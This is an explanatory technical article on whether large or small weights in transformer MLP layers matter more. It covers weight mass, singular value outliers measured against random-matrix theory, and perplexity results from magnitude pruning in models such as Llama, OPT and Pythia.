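# Large and small weights in transformer MLPs: what deleting them shows about their importance

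## Weights, weight mass and what it means for a weight to matter

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. A mid-sized model such as Meta's Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights, most of them in the feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (for multilayer perceptron). In each MLP matrix, nearly all the weights are close to zero, and a few are several times larger than the typical one.

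Looking at a model's weights does not show whether its output depends mainly on the few large ones or on the millions of small ones taken together. To find out, researchers have deleted, rounded or retrained chosen weights and measured how much worse the model predicts text afterwards. Interpreting these experiments requires a measure of the combined size of a group of weights, and an estimate of how much damage a deletion of that size would do if those weights had no special importance.

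### The MLP and the residual stream

A transformer is a stack of blocks. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in Llama-3-8B is 4,096 numbers long. Each block changes this vector $h$ twice, both times by addition:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(h'))$$

Before each step, "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately. Each update is added to the stream, so an MLP's error stays there for all later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

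The MLP of the original transformer had two matrices. One widened the token's vector, a nonlinearity set the negative values to zero, and the other matrix narrowed the result again. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the widening step with two matrices whose outputs multiply each other. By 2024 one version of this gated design, SwiGLU, was the most widely used in new language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024):

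$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth nonlinearity that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. In Llama-3-8B, the gate and up projections each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, and the down projection turns the 14,336 products (the hidden neurons) back into 4,096. These three matrices hold 80.8% of the weights in a block's attention and MLP matrices, compared with 66.8% in the older Llama-2-7B (Jokar, 2026, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*).

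In the down projection, the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ determines how strongly hidden neuron $j$ affects coordinate $i$ of the residual stream. Setting it to zero removes that one connection for every token and leaves the neuron's other 4,095 connections to the residual stream unchanged.

### Ablation and perplexity

Ablating a weight, a group of weights or a singular value (defined below) means setting it to zero and measuring what changes. This shows how much the rest of the trained model, left unchanged, depends on the missing part. Only retraining can test whether the model could have learned to do without that part.

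The usual yardstick is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

which is the exponential of the average loss per token, the loss being minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always hesitated evenly between ten tokens, one of them right, would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Because of the exponential, a fixed addition to the loss multiplies the perplexity: 0.1 more loss per token raises it by about 10%, and 2.3 more raises it tenfold.

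Perplexity averages over ordinary text, so it can hide the loss of a particular ability. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested this with rounding errors in a model's activations, the values it computes as it processes text. Where perplexity had risen by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5, the model kept 96% of its accuracy at induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt) but only 55% of its accuracy at retrieval. The retrieval test was shaky, since accuracy was only 27% to 46% even before any rounding. Still, a small rise in perplexity is weak evidence that a deletion was harmless.

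### Weight mass

The weight mass of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which mathematicians write as the squared Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F^2=\sum_{ij}w_{ij}^2$. Squaring is what makes the total independent of the coordinates one happens to use. Any matrix factors as $W=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect without stretching) and $S$ is diagonal. This is the singular value decomposition, which Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use to study trained transformers. The diagonal numbers $s_k$ are the singular values: each is the factor by which the matrix stretches its input along one special direction. Since $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ are both the identity,

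$$\|W\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)=\mathrm{tr}(VS^\top S V^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(S^\top S)=\sum_k s_k^2 .$$

The same mass can therefore be divided among entries or among singular values. The identity doesn't show whether large entries coincide with outlier singular values (those beyond the range of a comparable random matrix).

How much of the mass do the large entries hold? A bell curve gives a baseline. If the entries follow a Gaussian with mean zero, the entries more than $t$ standard deviations from zero hold the share

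$$2\,\big[\,t\,\varphi(t)+1-\Phi(t)\,\big]$$

of the mass, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The formula follows from integrating $z^2\varphi(z)$ by parts.

| Group of entries | Distance from zero, in standard deviations | Share of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 0.1% | more than 3.29 | 1.3% |
| Largest 1% | more than 2.58 | 8.5% |
| Largest 10% | more than 1.64 | 44% |
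| Smallest 50% | less than 0.67 | 7.1% |

The largest 1% of the weights and the smallest half hold nearly the same mass (the smallest 53% would match exactly). In a Llama-3-8B down projection, which has 58.7 million weights, these groups contain about 587,000 and 29 million weights. Deleting either group alone from the intact model removes about the same mass, so any big difference in damage needs an explanation.

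A bell curve is a fair first approximation to the distribution of weights. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey of OpenAI's GPT-2 models by the AI safety company Conjecture, found weight histograms that looked Gaussian and had few outliers. But the singular values of the same matrices followed a power law, which a matrix of independent Gaussian entries would not produce, so the arrangement of the weights is far from random. The arrangement does not affect the mass shares, which depend only on the weights' sizes. Tails heavier than a Gaussian's would raise the share of the top 1%, so a careful experiment computes the shares from the actual matrix.

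### Deleting by count, by mass and by position

Pruning papers mostly state the size of a deletion as a count. For example, "50% sparsity" means that half the weights are zero. Counts are a poor basis for comparing large and small weights, because equal numbers of weights can hold very different amounts of mass. Under the Gaussian baseline, the smallest 1% of a down projection's entries, 587,000 in all, hold about half a millionth of its mass, roughly as much as the single largest entry. We therefore learn little if deleting the top 1% hurts the model more than deleting the bottom 1%.

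Matching deletions by mass fixes that problem but doesn't control for position. Two deletions with the same count and the same mass can still fall in different layers, rows or columns. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) pruned Google's Gemma-2-2B to an average sparsity of 50% in two ways. They deleted either half of the weights in every layer, or 20% in the early layers, rising to 60% from the middle of the network onwards. Deleting fewer weights from the early layers lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with one pruning method and from 141 to 98 with another, even though the average sparsity was the same. All four figures come from badly damaged models, and the paper presents the result as preliminary.

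Pruning results can also depend on which weights are compared with each other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, got better results when they removed the same percentage of weights from each row of a matrix than when they ranked all its weights together, even when they ranked by plain magnitude. They saw no such advantage in image classifiers.

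### What even inputs would predict

Suppose an experimenter deletes some weights from a matrix $W$. The change is a matrix $\Delta$ that equals $-w_{ij}$ at each deleted entry and zero elsewhere, so $\|\Delta\|_F^2$ is exactly the deleted mass. For an input $x$ the output shifts by $\Delta x$. Averaged over inputs, the squared size of the shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta x\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta x x^\top\Delta^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta\,\Sigma\,\Delta^\top),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

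Gupte and colleagues call this quantity the perturbation energy. Now let the inputs be even: mean zero, uncorrelated with each other, and all of the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$ and

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta x\|^2=\sigma^2\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 .$$

The expected squared error is the deleted mass times a constant, whether the deleted weights are large or small, scattered or clustered. By the same argument, the full output has expected squared size $\sigma^2\|W\|_F^2$, so deleting 8.5% of the mass causes an error with 8.5% of the output's expected squared size, or about 29% of its typical length. Deleting the smallest half of the weights causes an error of 27% of the typical length. Neither error is small, but the null expectation for the results that follow is that they are nearly equal in size.

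Real inputs differ in size. If they are still uncorrelated, *BARQ* (2026) proves that the formula becomes $\sum_{ij}\sigma_j^2\Delta_{ij}^2$, so each deleted weight counts in proportion to the variance of the input it multiplies. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has two inputs. In such a neuron, a weight of 1 on an input of typical size 1 would contribute 1 to the output, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100 would contribute 10. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, would delete the 0.1 weight even though it contributes more. Inputs can differ this much in real models. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models above roughly six billion parameters, a few coordinates of the hidden state are about 100 times larger than the rest. Their pruning score, Wanda, multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of its input, $|w_{ij}|\cdot\|x_j\|$.

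For an input vector of length 1, the squared output error can never exceed the deleted mass. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) uses this bound to justify magnitude pruning when no data are available. If an input of the same length is spread evenly over $n$ coordinates, the error is $n$ times smaller than the bound. In the Llama-3-8B down projection, $n$ is 14,336, so the most extreme input, concentrated on one coordinate, could make a weight count 14,336 times as much as its mass would suggest.

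When inputs are correlated, the errors from deleting their weights can add up or cancel. If a hundred deleted weights in one row have the same value and their inputs always rise and fall together, the squared error is a hundred times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs of the same size. If some of those weights had the opposite sign, their errors could cancel instead. Small weights are so numerous that their errors have more opportunity to add up or cancel.

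Uneven inputs do not by themselves make large weights matter more than small ones, or the reverse. If the deleted weights were scattered over the columns without regard to the inputs, strong and weak inputs would average out, as would the correlations if the signs were random, and mass would again predict the error. A group of weights affects the layer's output more than its mass would predict only if the weights multiply strong inputs, or inputs whose errors reinforce one another.

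### From one layer's output to the whole model

The error described so far is in the output of one matrix, but experimenters usually measure the loss of the whole model, many layers further on. Later blocks may be insensitive to an error, pass it on or amplify it. *Preserving Deep Representations In One-Shot Pruning* (2024) explains that pruning one layer leaves the weights of later layers unchanged but changes their inputs.

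A second-order expansion of the loss keeps the two effects apart. In the approximation that *Align, Then Correct* (2026) describes, the curvature of the loss splits into an input part and an output part. At a trained model, where the gradient is close to zero, deleting weights then raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_z\,\Delta\,\Sigma\,\Delta^\top\big),$$

where $H_z$ measures how strongly the final loss reacts to errors in each direction of the layer's output. For a single deleted weight this is $\tfrac12\,w_{ij}^2\,\Sigma_{jj}\,(H_z)_{ii}$: the weight's mass, times the size of the input it reads, times the sensitivity of the output it feeds. If $\Sigma$ and $H_z$ are both multiples of the identity, the loss rises in proportion to mass. A group of weights can exceed its share only through uneven inputs or through later layers that amplify its errors, at least while the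 deletion is small enough for the expansion to hold.

Later layers can be very selective. In the activation experiments mentioned above, rounding to three bits left 0.1% of the model's induction accuracy. Gaussian noise of the same size in each channel left 68%, and so did the rounding errors themselves once the experimenters had randomised their signs. Gupte and colleagues found a mismatch of another kind in Gemma-2-2B. The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy of their own and yet suffered the most damage, which the paper puts down to errors arriving from earlier layers. (The damage there was to sparse autoencoders, tools that split activations into interpretable features, and not to perplexity.)

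One result seems to point the other way. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\widehat W)\approx \mathrm{PPL}(W)+\sum_l \alpha_l\,\frac{\|\Delta_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_F^2},$$

with one constant $\alpha_l$ for each weight matrix. For a deletion the fraction is simply the share of that matrix's mass that has gone, so the formula predicts nearly equal damage from the top 1% and the bottom half. It also predicted the measured perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B well when they rounded its weights to between three and eight bits.

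The theorem's success with rounding does not carry over to deletions. The theorem applies only to small changes, and deleting 7% or 8% of the mass is already a larger change than the best three-bit rounding of Gaussian values makes (about 3.5%). It also assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions within a matrix, which is close to assuming that only the amount of mass deleted from the matrix matters. Their rounding method first rotates the weights, which spreads the errors over all of them and lets differences between individual weights average out, whereas a deletion removes particular weights. And they checked the curvature assumption on OPT-125M, a much smaller model from Meta, using at most 768 weights from any one matrix and only 25 from each when they covered the whole network. A sample that small would almost certainly miss a super weight, a single weight whose removal raises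 perplexity by orders of magnitude.

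## When large entries produce large singular values

The squared entries of a matrix have the same sum as its squared singular values, but a few large entries do not always produce a few large singular values. A few hundred large entries in one row can raise one singular value well above the rest, while the same entries scattered over the matrix leave the singular values almost unchanged. A matrix with no large entries can also have a large singular value. Telling which of these happens in a real MLP requires knowing how its entries are distributed and what singular values a random matrix of the same size and variance would have.

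### What the weights of trained MLPs look like

Conjecture's description of GPT-2's weights as nearly Gaussian was based on how the histograms looked. The post shows one MLP matrix from GPT-2 medium and reports that the other weight matrices look similar to it. Some readers objected in the comments. One found that exponential curves fitted some of the post's distributions better than Gaussians did, and another thought the distributions looked like mixtures of many Gaussians, which would have heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

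Measurements on newer models mostly support the Gaussian description. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on quantization (storing weights at low precision), compared each weight matrix of Llama-2-7B with its best-fitting Gaussian. It measured the largest gap between their cumulative distribution curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), which was under 1% for the gate, up and down projections in every layer. The attention query and key matrices fitted less well because their tails were slightly heavier.

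Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a curve with a shape and a scale parameter to the weight magnitudes in each matrix of 12 models from seven families. Gaussian weights would give a shape of about 1.20. The medians for the trained MLP matrices all fell between 1.186 and 1.204, although the scale varied more than tenfold across families and layers. In five Pythia models, whose starting weights are public, training had moved the MLP weights a long way but hardly changed the shape. Conjecture had guessed instead that weights look Gaussian because they start Gaussian and training does not move them far.

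None of this rules out a small number of very large weights. A 1% gap between the curves is compatible with about 450,000 outliers among the 45 million weights in a Llama-2-7B down projection. Ding discards the largest and smallest 10% of magnitudes before fitting, and in a Gaussian matrix that top 10% accounts for 44% of the sum of squared weights. In *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that the distributions of the gate, up and down projections in Llama-3.2-1B are much more similar to one another than those of the attention matrices are. But they plotted only 2,000 randomly chosen weights for each type of matrix. If one weight in 100,000 were very large, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 98% of the time.

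There is also evidence that the weights are not Gaussian. *Learning from Students* (2024) fitted Student's t-distribution, a bell curve whose tails get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease. The t-distribution matched an MLP matrix from Mistral-7B better than a Gaussian did, at both small and large values. For most of the models, the best fit had single-digit degrees of freedom. According to the paper, the curve becomes practically Gaussian at about ten.

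If the weights followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the largest 1% would hold about 18% of the mass instead of 8.5%, and the smallest half about 5% instead of 7%. Deleting the top 1% would then remove more than three times as much mass as deleting the bottom half, so comparing the two deletions would no longer be fair. Mistral-7B is also one of Ding's 12 models, so the two results are compatible only if the heavier tails lie mostly outside the middle 80% that Ding fitted.

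A t-distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. The weights in a matrix could form such a mixture if some rows or columns were larger overall than others, and the large weights would then tend to share rows or columns. Ding found a related pattern among small weights. Some early MLP layers of a Qwen model had an extra population of unusually small weights, and in the block Ding examined, much of it came from hidden neurons whose weights were all small.

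### Where the largest entries are

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, searched Llama-2-7B for extreme weights. They divided the largest value in each column of every matrix by the column's mean. The high ratios were in a few specific columns of the down projections in the second layer and the last two layers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) also places most super weights in the down projection.

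The ratio that An and colleagues used is high for a column with one huge weight among ordinary ones, but low for a column whose weights are all large. Their result therefore locates the most extreme weights but doesn't show how many large weights share a row or column.

*House of Cards* (2024) lists the positions of what it calls massive weights in 18 models, all in early layers, between layers 2 and 6. The list is weaker evidence about large entries than the term "massive weights" suggests, because the weights were selected by the size of the hidden values inside the MLP, not by their own size.

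Whether a weight counts as large also depends on its matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, found that MLP weights in TinyLlama, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B are smaller in magnitude on average than attention weights, and vary less. The paper contains contradictory statements about the trend with depth. In GPT-2 small and medium, Conjecture found that the matrices that write to the residual stream, including the MLP's output matrix, grow from block to block. It therefore makes sense to measure an entry in standard deviations of its own matrix.

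### The singular values of a random matrix

Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $m\le n$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Each row has a length of about $s\sqrt n$. If the rows were exactly perpendicular to each other, all $m$ singular values would equal that length. Random rows overlap slightly, which spreads the singular values out on both sides. When the matrix is large, nearly all of them lie between

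$$\nu_-=s(\sqrt n-\sqrt m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu_+=s(\sqrt n+\sqrt m),$$

with density

$$P(\nu)=\frac{1}{\pi s^2 m\,\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)} .$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Staats and colleagues use as their reference for trained transformers. The singular values inside the range form the bulk, and outliers can lie above or below it. The formula depends on the entries only through their variance, so the shape of their histogram doesn't matter as long as they are independent and their variance is finite.

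Training can break the independence part of the assumption without leaving any sign in the histogram. Shuffling a trained matrix's entries would leave the histogram unchanged but could greatly change the singular values.

### How strong a pattern must be to stand out

Now add a pattern to the random matrix $X$:

$$W = X + t\,uv^\top,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1 and $t$ is the strength of the pattern. On its own, $t\,uv^\top$ has a single nonzero singular value, $t$. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the largest singular value of the sum as the matrix grows. Rescaled to noise of standard deviation $s$, their result for Gaussian noise is

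$$\nu_{\max}(W)\;\to\;\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sqrt{(t^2+s^2m)(t^2+s^2n)}}{t} & \text{if } t> s\,(mn)^{1/4},\\[2ex] s(\sqrt m+\sqrt n) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise. Above it, one singular value separates from the bulk and is always larger than $t$, because the noise adds to it. A pattern can therefore stand out even if it is weaker than the largest singular value of the noise.

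The threshold can also be expressed in terms of mass. The pattern has mass $t^2$ and the noise has mass of about $s^2mn$, so the pattern separates from the noise when its mass exceeds a fraction $1/\sqrt{mn}$ of the noise's mass. For a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, this fraction is about 0.015%.

Rotating Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so the theorem applies whether $u$ and $v$ are spread over all coordinates or concentrated on a few. It therefore covers large entries in fixed places. It also allows several patterns at once, provided their number stays fixed as the matrix grows.

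To apply it, treat the group of large entries as a matrix with zeros everywhere else. The singular values of that matrix are the strengths $t$. A single entry of size $w$ has strength $w$. If $k$ entries of size $w$ share a row, the strength is the length of that row, $w\sqrt k$. If no two of them share a row or a column, the group has $k$ nonzero singular values, each equal to $w$, and adding more such entries makes none of them larger.

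### A worked example

The following matrix is invented. It has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, the shape of a down projection in Llama-2-7B, and its entries are independent Gaussian noise with $s=0.02$. The noise has a mass of about 18,035. Its singular values lie between 0.82 and 3.38, and the threshold for a pattern is

$$0.02\times(4096\times 11008)^{1/4}\approx 1.64 .$$

Adding 0.2 to each of 400 entries puts them about ten standard deviations from zero, whereas the largest of 45 million Gaussian entries would be at about 5.6. Together they add a mass of $400\times0.2^2=16$, or 0.09% of the total.

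If all 400 are in one row, their strength is $0.2\times\sqrt{400}=4$, and a singular value appears at

$$\frac{\sqrt{(16+1.638)(16+4.403)}}{4}\approx 4.74,$$

well clear of the bulk. A simpler argument confirms most of this. The largest singular value of a matrix is never smaller than the length of its longest row, and the row in question now has a length of about $\sqrt{4.403+16}\approx4.52$.

If no two of the 400 entries share a row or a column, each counts as a separate pattern with a strength of 0.2, about an eighth of the threshold, and no outlier appears. The theorem assumes a small fixed number of patterns, and there are 400 here. But the largest singular value of a sum of matrices cannot exceed the sum of their largest singular values, so it can rise to at most 3.58.

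Other arrangements give other results, as the table shows for the same 400 entries.

| Arrangement of the 400 entries | Greatest strength | Largest singular value of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|
| One row, any signs | 4.0 | 4.74 |
| One column, any signs | 4.0 | 4.74 |
| A 20 by 20 block, all of one sign | 4.0 | 4.74 |
| A 20 by 20 block, random signs | about 1.7 | about 3.38, no visible outlier |
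| No two in the same row or column | 0.2 | about 3.38, no outlier |

The signs of the entries matter in a block but not in a single row, which has the same length whatever its signs. When the signs in a block agree, all its rows point in the same direction and reinforce each other. When the signs are random, the rows point in different directions and the block only just reaches the threshold.

Crossing the threshold takes 68 entries of 0.2 in one row. A lone entry would have to exceed 1.64, which is 82 standard deviations. Weights that extreme are possible. The formal definition of a weight outlier in An and colleagues requires an entry to be more than 1,000 times the average magnitude in its row, which is roughly 800 standard deviations or more if the row is otherwise Gaussian. A down-projection entry that met this definition would produce an outlier singular value by itself, but an isolated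 entry at 20 or 50 standard deviations would not.

The individual weights needn't be extreme either. Doubling every entry in one row of the invented matrix would make the largest singular value about 4.45, but about 95% of that row's weights would still be smaller in magnitude than four standard deviations of the original noise.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also calculated how closely the outlier's singular vectors match the original pattern. With all 400 entries in one row, the left singular vector has about 88% of its squared length on that row's coordinate, and the right one has about 76% along the direction of the 400 entries. One could therefore find the large entries from the top singular vectors in this case, but not when the entries are scattered.

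### Large singular values without large entries

The reverse case starts from the same noise and adds a pattern of strength 10 whose vectors are spread evenly, so that each coordinate of $u$ is $\pm1/\sqrt{4096}$ and each coordinate of $v$ is $\pm1/\sqrt{11008}$. The pattern changes every entry by

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{4096\times11008}}\approx0.0015,$$

or about 7% of one standard deviation. No histogram would show it. The standard deviation of the entries rises from 0.0200 to 0.0201, yet the matrix now has a singular value of 10.3, three times the upper end of the range. The pattern holds about 0.55% of the mass, six times as much as the 400 large entries did.

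Many such patterns can be present at once. A hundred of them with independent random signs would account for about 36% of the mass, but the entries would still look Gaussian, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. The histogram would only be somewhat wider, with a standard deviation of 0.025.

This would explain why Conjecture found power-law singular values in GPT-2 even though the weight histograms look Gaussian. The weights may well have Gaussian sizes, but they are not independent of one another.

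### Evidence from other models

Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of weight matrices in three models with the Marchenko–Pastur range, which they calculated from each matrix's measured variance. In block 10 of Pythia-410M, the up and down projections have outliers both above and below the range. In the same block of Llama-3.1-8B, the gate and up projections also have outliers at both ends, but the down projection has none at the lower end. A singular value below the range marks a direction in which the matrix is unusually weak. Adding large entries to noise should not produce one, so these low outliers are a sign of structure that has little to do with the largest weights.

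Pythia-410M is the best available check outside GPT-2 because Ding's sample includes it and Staats and colleagues studied a version trained on deduplicated text. The middle of its MLP weight distribution is nearly Gaussian, and its MLP matrices have clear outlier singular values. This is consistent with many small aligned changes producing the outliers, but doesn't prove it, because Ding's fit leaves out the largest 10% of the weights.

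In the attention matrices, heavy tails and outlier singular values sometimes occur together, but not always. The query matrices have heavier tails than the MLP matrices in Llama-2-7B, and they have large outlier singular values in all three models that Staats and colleagues studied. The value matrices fit a Gaussian to within 1% in Llama-2-7B, but they have large outlier singular values in Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B.

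In the Llama models, the two properties seem to occur in different parts of the MLP, with the most extreme weights in the down projection and the low outlier singular values in the gate and up projections. But the comparison mixes models and layers. An and colleagues found their extreme weights in the second layer and the last two layers of Llama-2-7B, while the detailed plots in Staats and colleagues cover blocks 5, 10 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. A down projection from the second layer might look quite different from the ones plotted.

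Staats and colleagues also found a clue to where the outlying singular values come from. In the up projection of block 10 of BERT, an older language model from Google, the singular vectors of the outliers line up with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. The overlap exceeds 0.5, whereas the best match among random directions in a space of that size would be about 0.12. Training has evidently strengthened or weakened the matrix along these directions. If such a direction involves many coordinates, the change is spread over many weights. But a few coordinates of the hidden state can be far larger than the rest, and a direction concentrated on those would put the change into a few columns, where it could produce large entries.

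Two computations on the weights alone would distinguish these cases. One recomputes a matrix's singular values after setting its largest entries to zero, and the other recomputes them after shuffling all the entries. Outlying singular values that remain after the largest entries are removed but disappear after shuffling must come from how the ordinary-sized weights are arranged.

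## Deleting the smallest weights and deleting the largest

Engineers have long deleted the smallest weights of neural networks because zeros save memory and computation. Deleting the largest weights has no such practical use, so there are many measurements of what a language model loses when its small weights are deleted, but very few for its large weights.

### How magnitude pruning works

Magnitude pruning deletes a chosen fraction of the weights, say 50%. The program sorts the weights within each comparison group by absolute value, sets the smallest 50% to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs no text and no run of the model, which *Thanos* (2025), a paper on a rival pruning method, lists as a key advantage. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that magnitude pruning can remove the bulk of the weights around zero, leaving only the two tails of the bell curve.

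Weights can be ranked across the whole model or within a single matrix, row or column. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) distinguishes global pruning, which sorts all the weights together, from layerwise pruning, which sorts each layer separately. In work on language models, a "layer" here usually means a single matrix. In Llama-7B, MLP weights are smaller on average than attention weights, so deleting the smallest weights in a global ranking would remove a larger share of the MLP weights, whereas ranking per matrix removes the same share from every matrix. Ranking within a row compares all the weights that contribute to one output, and ranking within a column compares all the weights applied to one input.

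Ranking entries across the whole matrix and deleting the smallest half removes the least mass of any way to delete half the entries. If the mass removed determined the damage, this method would also do the least damage.

### Essential sparsity

The best-known estimate of how many small weights a transformer can do without comes from *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The study covered BERT-base, three OPT models with between 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, and several image models. Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues deleted the smallest weights of each pretrained model in one step, then fine-tuned the remaining weights on each task, with the same training settings at every level of pruning. The language tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage and solving short arithmetic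 problems.

They defined essential sparsity as the point just before performance gives way. If $E(s)$ is the model's score after it has lost its smallest fraction $s$ of weights, then $s$ is the essential sparsity when

$$E(s)\ge E(0)-\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad E(s+\rho)<E(0)-\epsilon$$

for a small further deletion $\rho$. They set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 1%.

All the models could lose roughly 30% to 50% of their weights without a significant drop in performance. BERT-base lost 21.5% with no drop on any of the tasks and broke down at around 60%. OPT-1.3B has about ten times as many weights, yet it broke down beyond 40% on an entailment task. Jaiswal and colleagues concluded from how abruptly performance began to fall that pretrained knowledge resides in a fraction of high-magnitude weights.

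They also remarked that most of BERT's small weights lie in its feed-forward layers, but this is due more to the size of those layers than to the values of their weights. The MLP's second matrix seems to account for 7.3 of the 21.5 percentage points, close to the 7.2 that would be proportional to its third of the weights in a BERT block.

Fine-tuning complicates the result because it can adjust the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. Sun and colleagues, who introduced Wanda, deleted the smallest half of the weights in each matrix of LLaMA-7B. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29, and up to a day of fine-tuning lowered it to 12.43.

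Jaiswal and colleagues skipped fine-tuning for only one model, the chatbot Vicuna-7B, which they tested on the MMLU exam questions. They again report that deleting weights does no harm up to a point, after which accuracy drops. That point is very unlikely to be as high as 50% of the weights. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, from which Vicuna derives, its MMLU accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so LLaMA-7B lost about 60% of its margin over chance.

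### Plain magnitude pruning in larger and newer models

The 30% to 50% range does not hold for language models in general. Sun and colleagues pruned OPT-13B and Pythia-12B without retraining, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) did the same to Google's Gemma 3 1B. The table lists the resulting perplexities and the share of the mass that each deletion would remove if the weights were Gaussian.

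| Smallest weights deleted | Share of mass | OPT-13B | Pythia-12B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.13 | 8.59 | 64.2 |
| 10% | 0.05% | 14.45 | 127.76 | not given |
| 20% | 0.4% | about 9,000 | about 200,000 | 93.8 |
| 30% | 1.5% | about 10,000 | about 700,000 | 333 |
| 40% | 3.5% | about 10,000 | about 200,000 | 4,472 |
| 50% | 7.1% | about 10,000 | about 300,000 | over 1,000,000 |

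Deleting the smallest 20% of Pythia-12B's weights makes it predict text worse than uniform random guessing. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 50,000, and the pruned model's perplexity is higher.

The LLaMA models tolerate deletion much better, and tolerance mostly increases with size. With half the weights deleted, perplexity tripled in LLaMA-7B but rose only from 3.56 to 5.90 in LLaMA-65B. But *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that perplexity in Llama 3.2 1B, a small recent model from the same family, rose from 17.7 to 2,583 at 50%.

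Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in task scores. LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed competitive up to 30% or 40% pruning, while Llama-3.2-3B dropped sharply before 20%. They attribute this to small, highly optimised models having less redundant capacity. They used pruning methods other than plain magnitude, including some that remove whole layers, so their result supports the trend but doesn't directly measure the effect of small weights.

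### Deleting the largest weights, or random ones

Deleting equal numbers of the largest, the smallest and randomly chosen weights is a flawed control, because each deletion removes a different share of the matrix's sum of squares. In a Gaussian matrix, the smallest half of the weights by magnitude holds 7% of that sum, a random half about 50% and the largest half 93%. Deleting the smallest weights would therefore do the least damage even if no weight had any special importance. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* describes random pruning as a "common straw man", useful mainly for debugging.

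A fair test would remove equal mass from the same matrix each time. With Gaussian weights, deleting the smallest 50%, a random 7.1% or the largest 0.8% removes the same mass. In a Llama-2-7B down projection, these groups contain about 22.5 million, 3.2 million and 360,000 weights. A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to autumn 2026 found no such comparison in MLP matrices or anywhere else in a language model. It also found no full largest-first curve to compare with the many smallest-first ones.

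A few experiments come close to parts of it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* describes an attempt to find critical weights in five models by magnitude alone. Deleting the candidates had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that even one of a model's largest weights can be dispensable. It is weak evidence about the largest 1% as a group, because a search for individual critical weights presumably picks out only a few. Even the deletion of 7,000 large weights in Llama-7B, discussed in the next section, involved only about one weight in a million.

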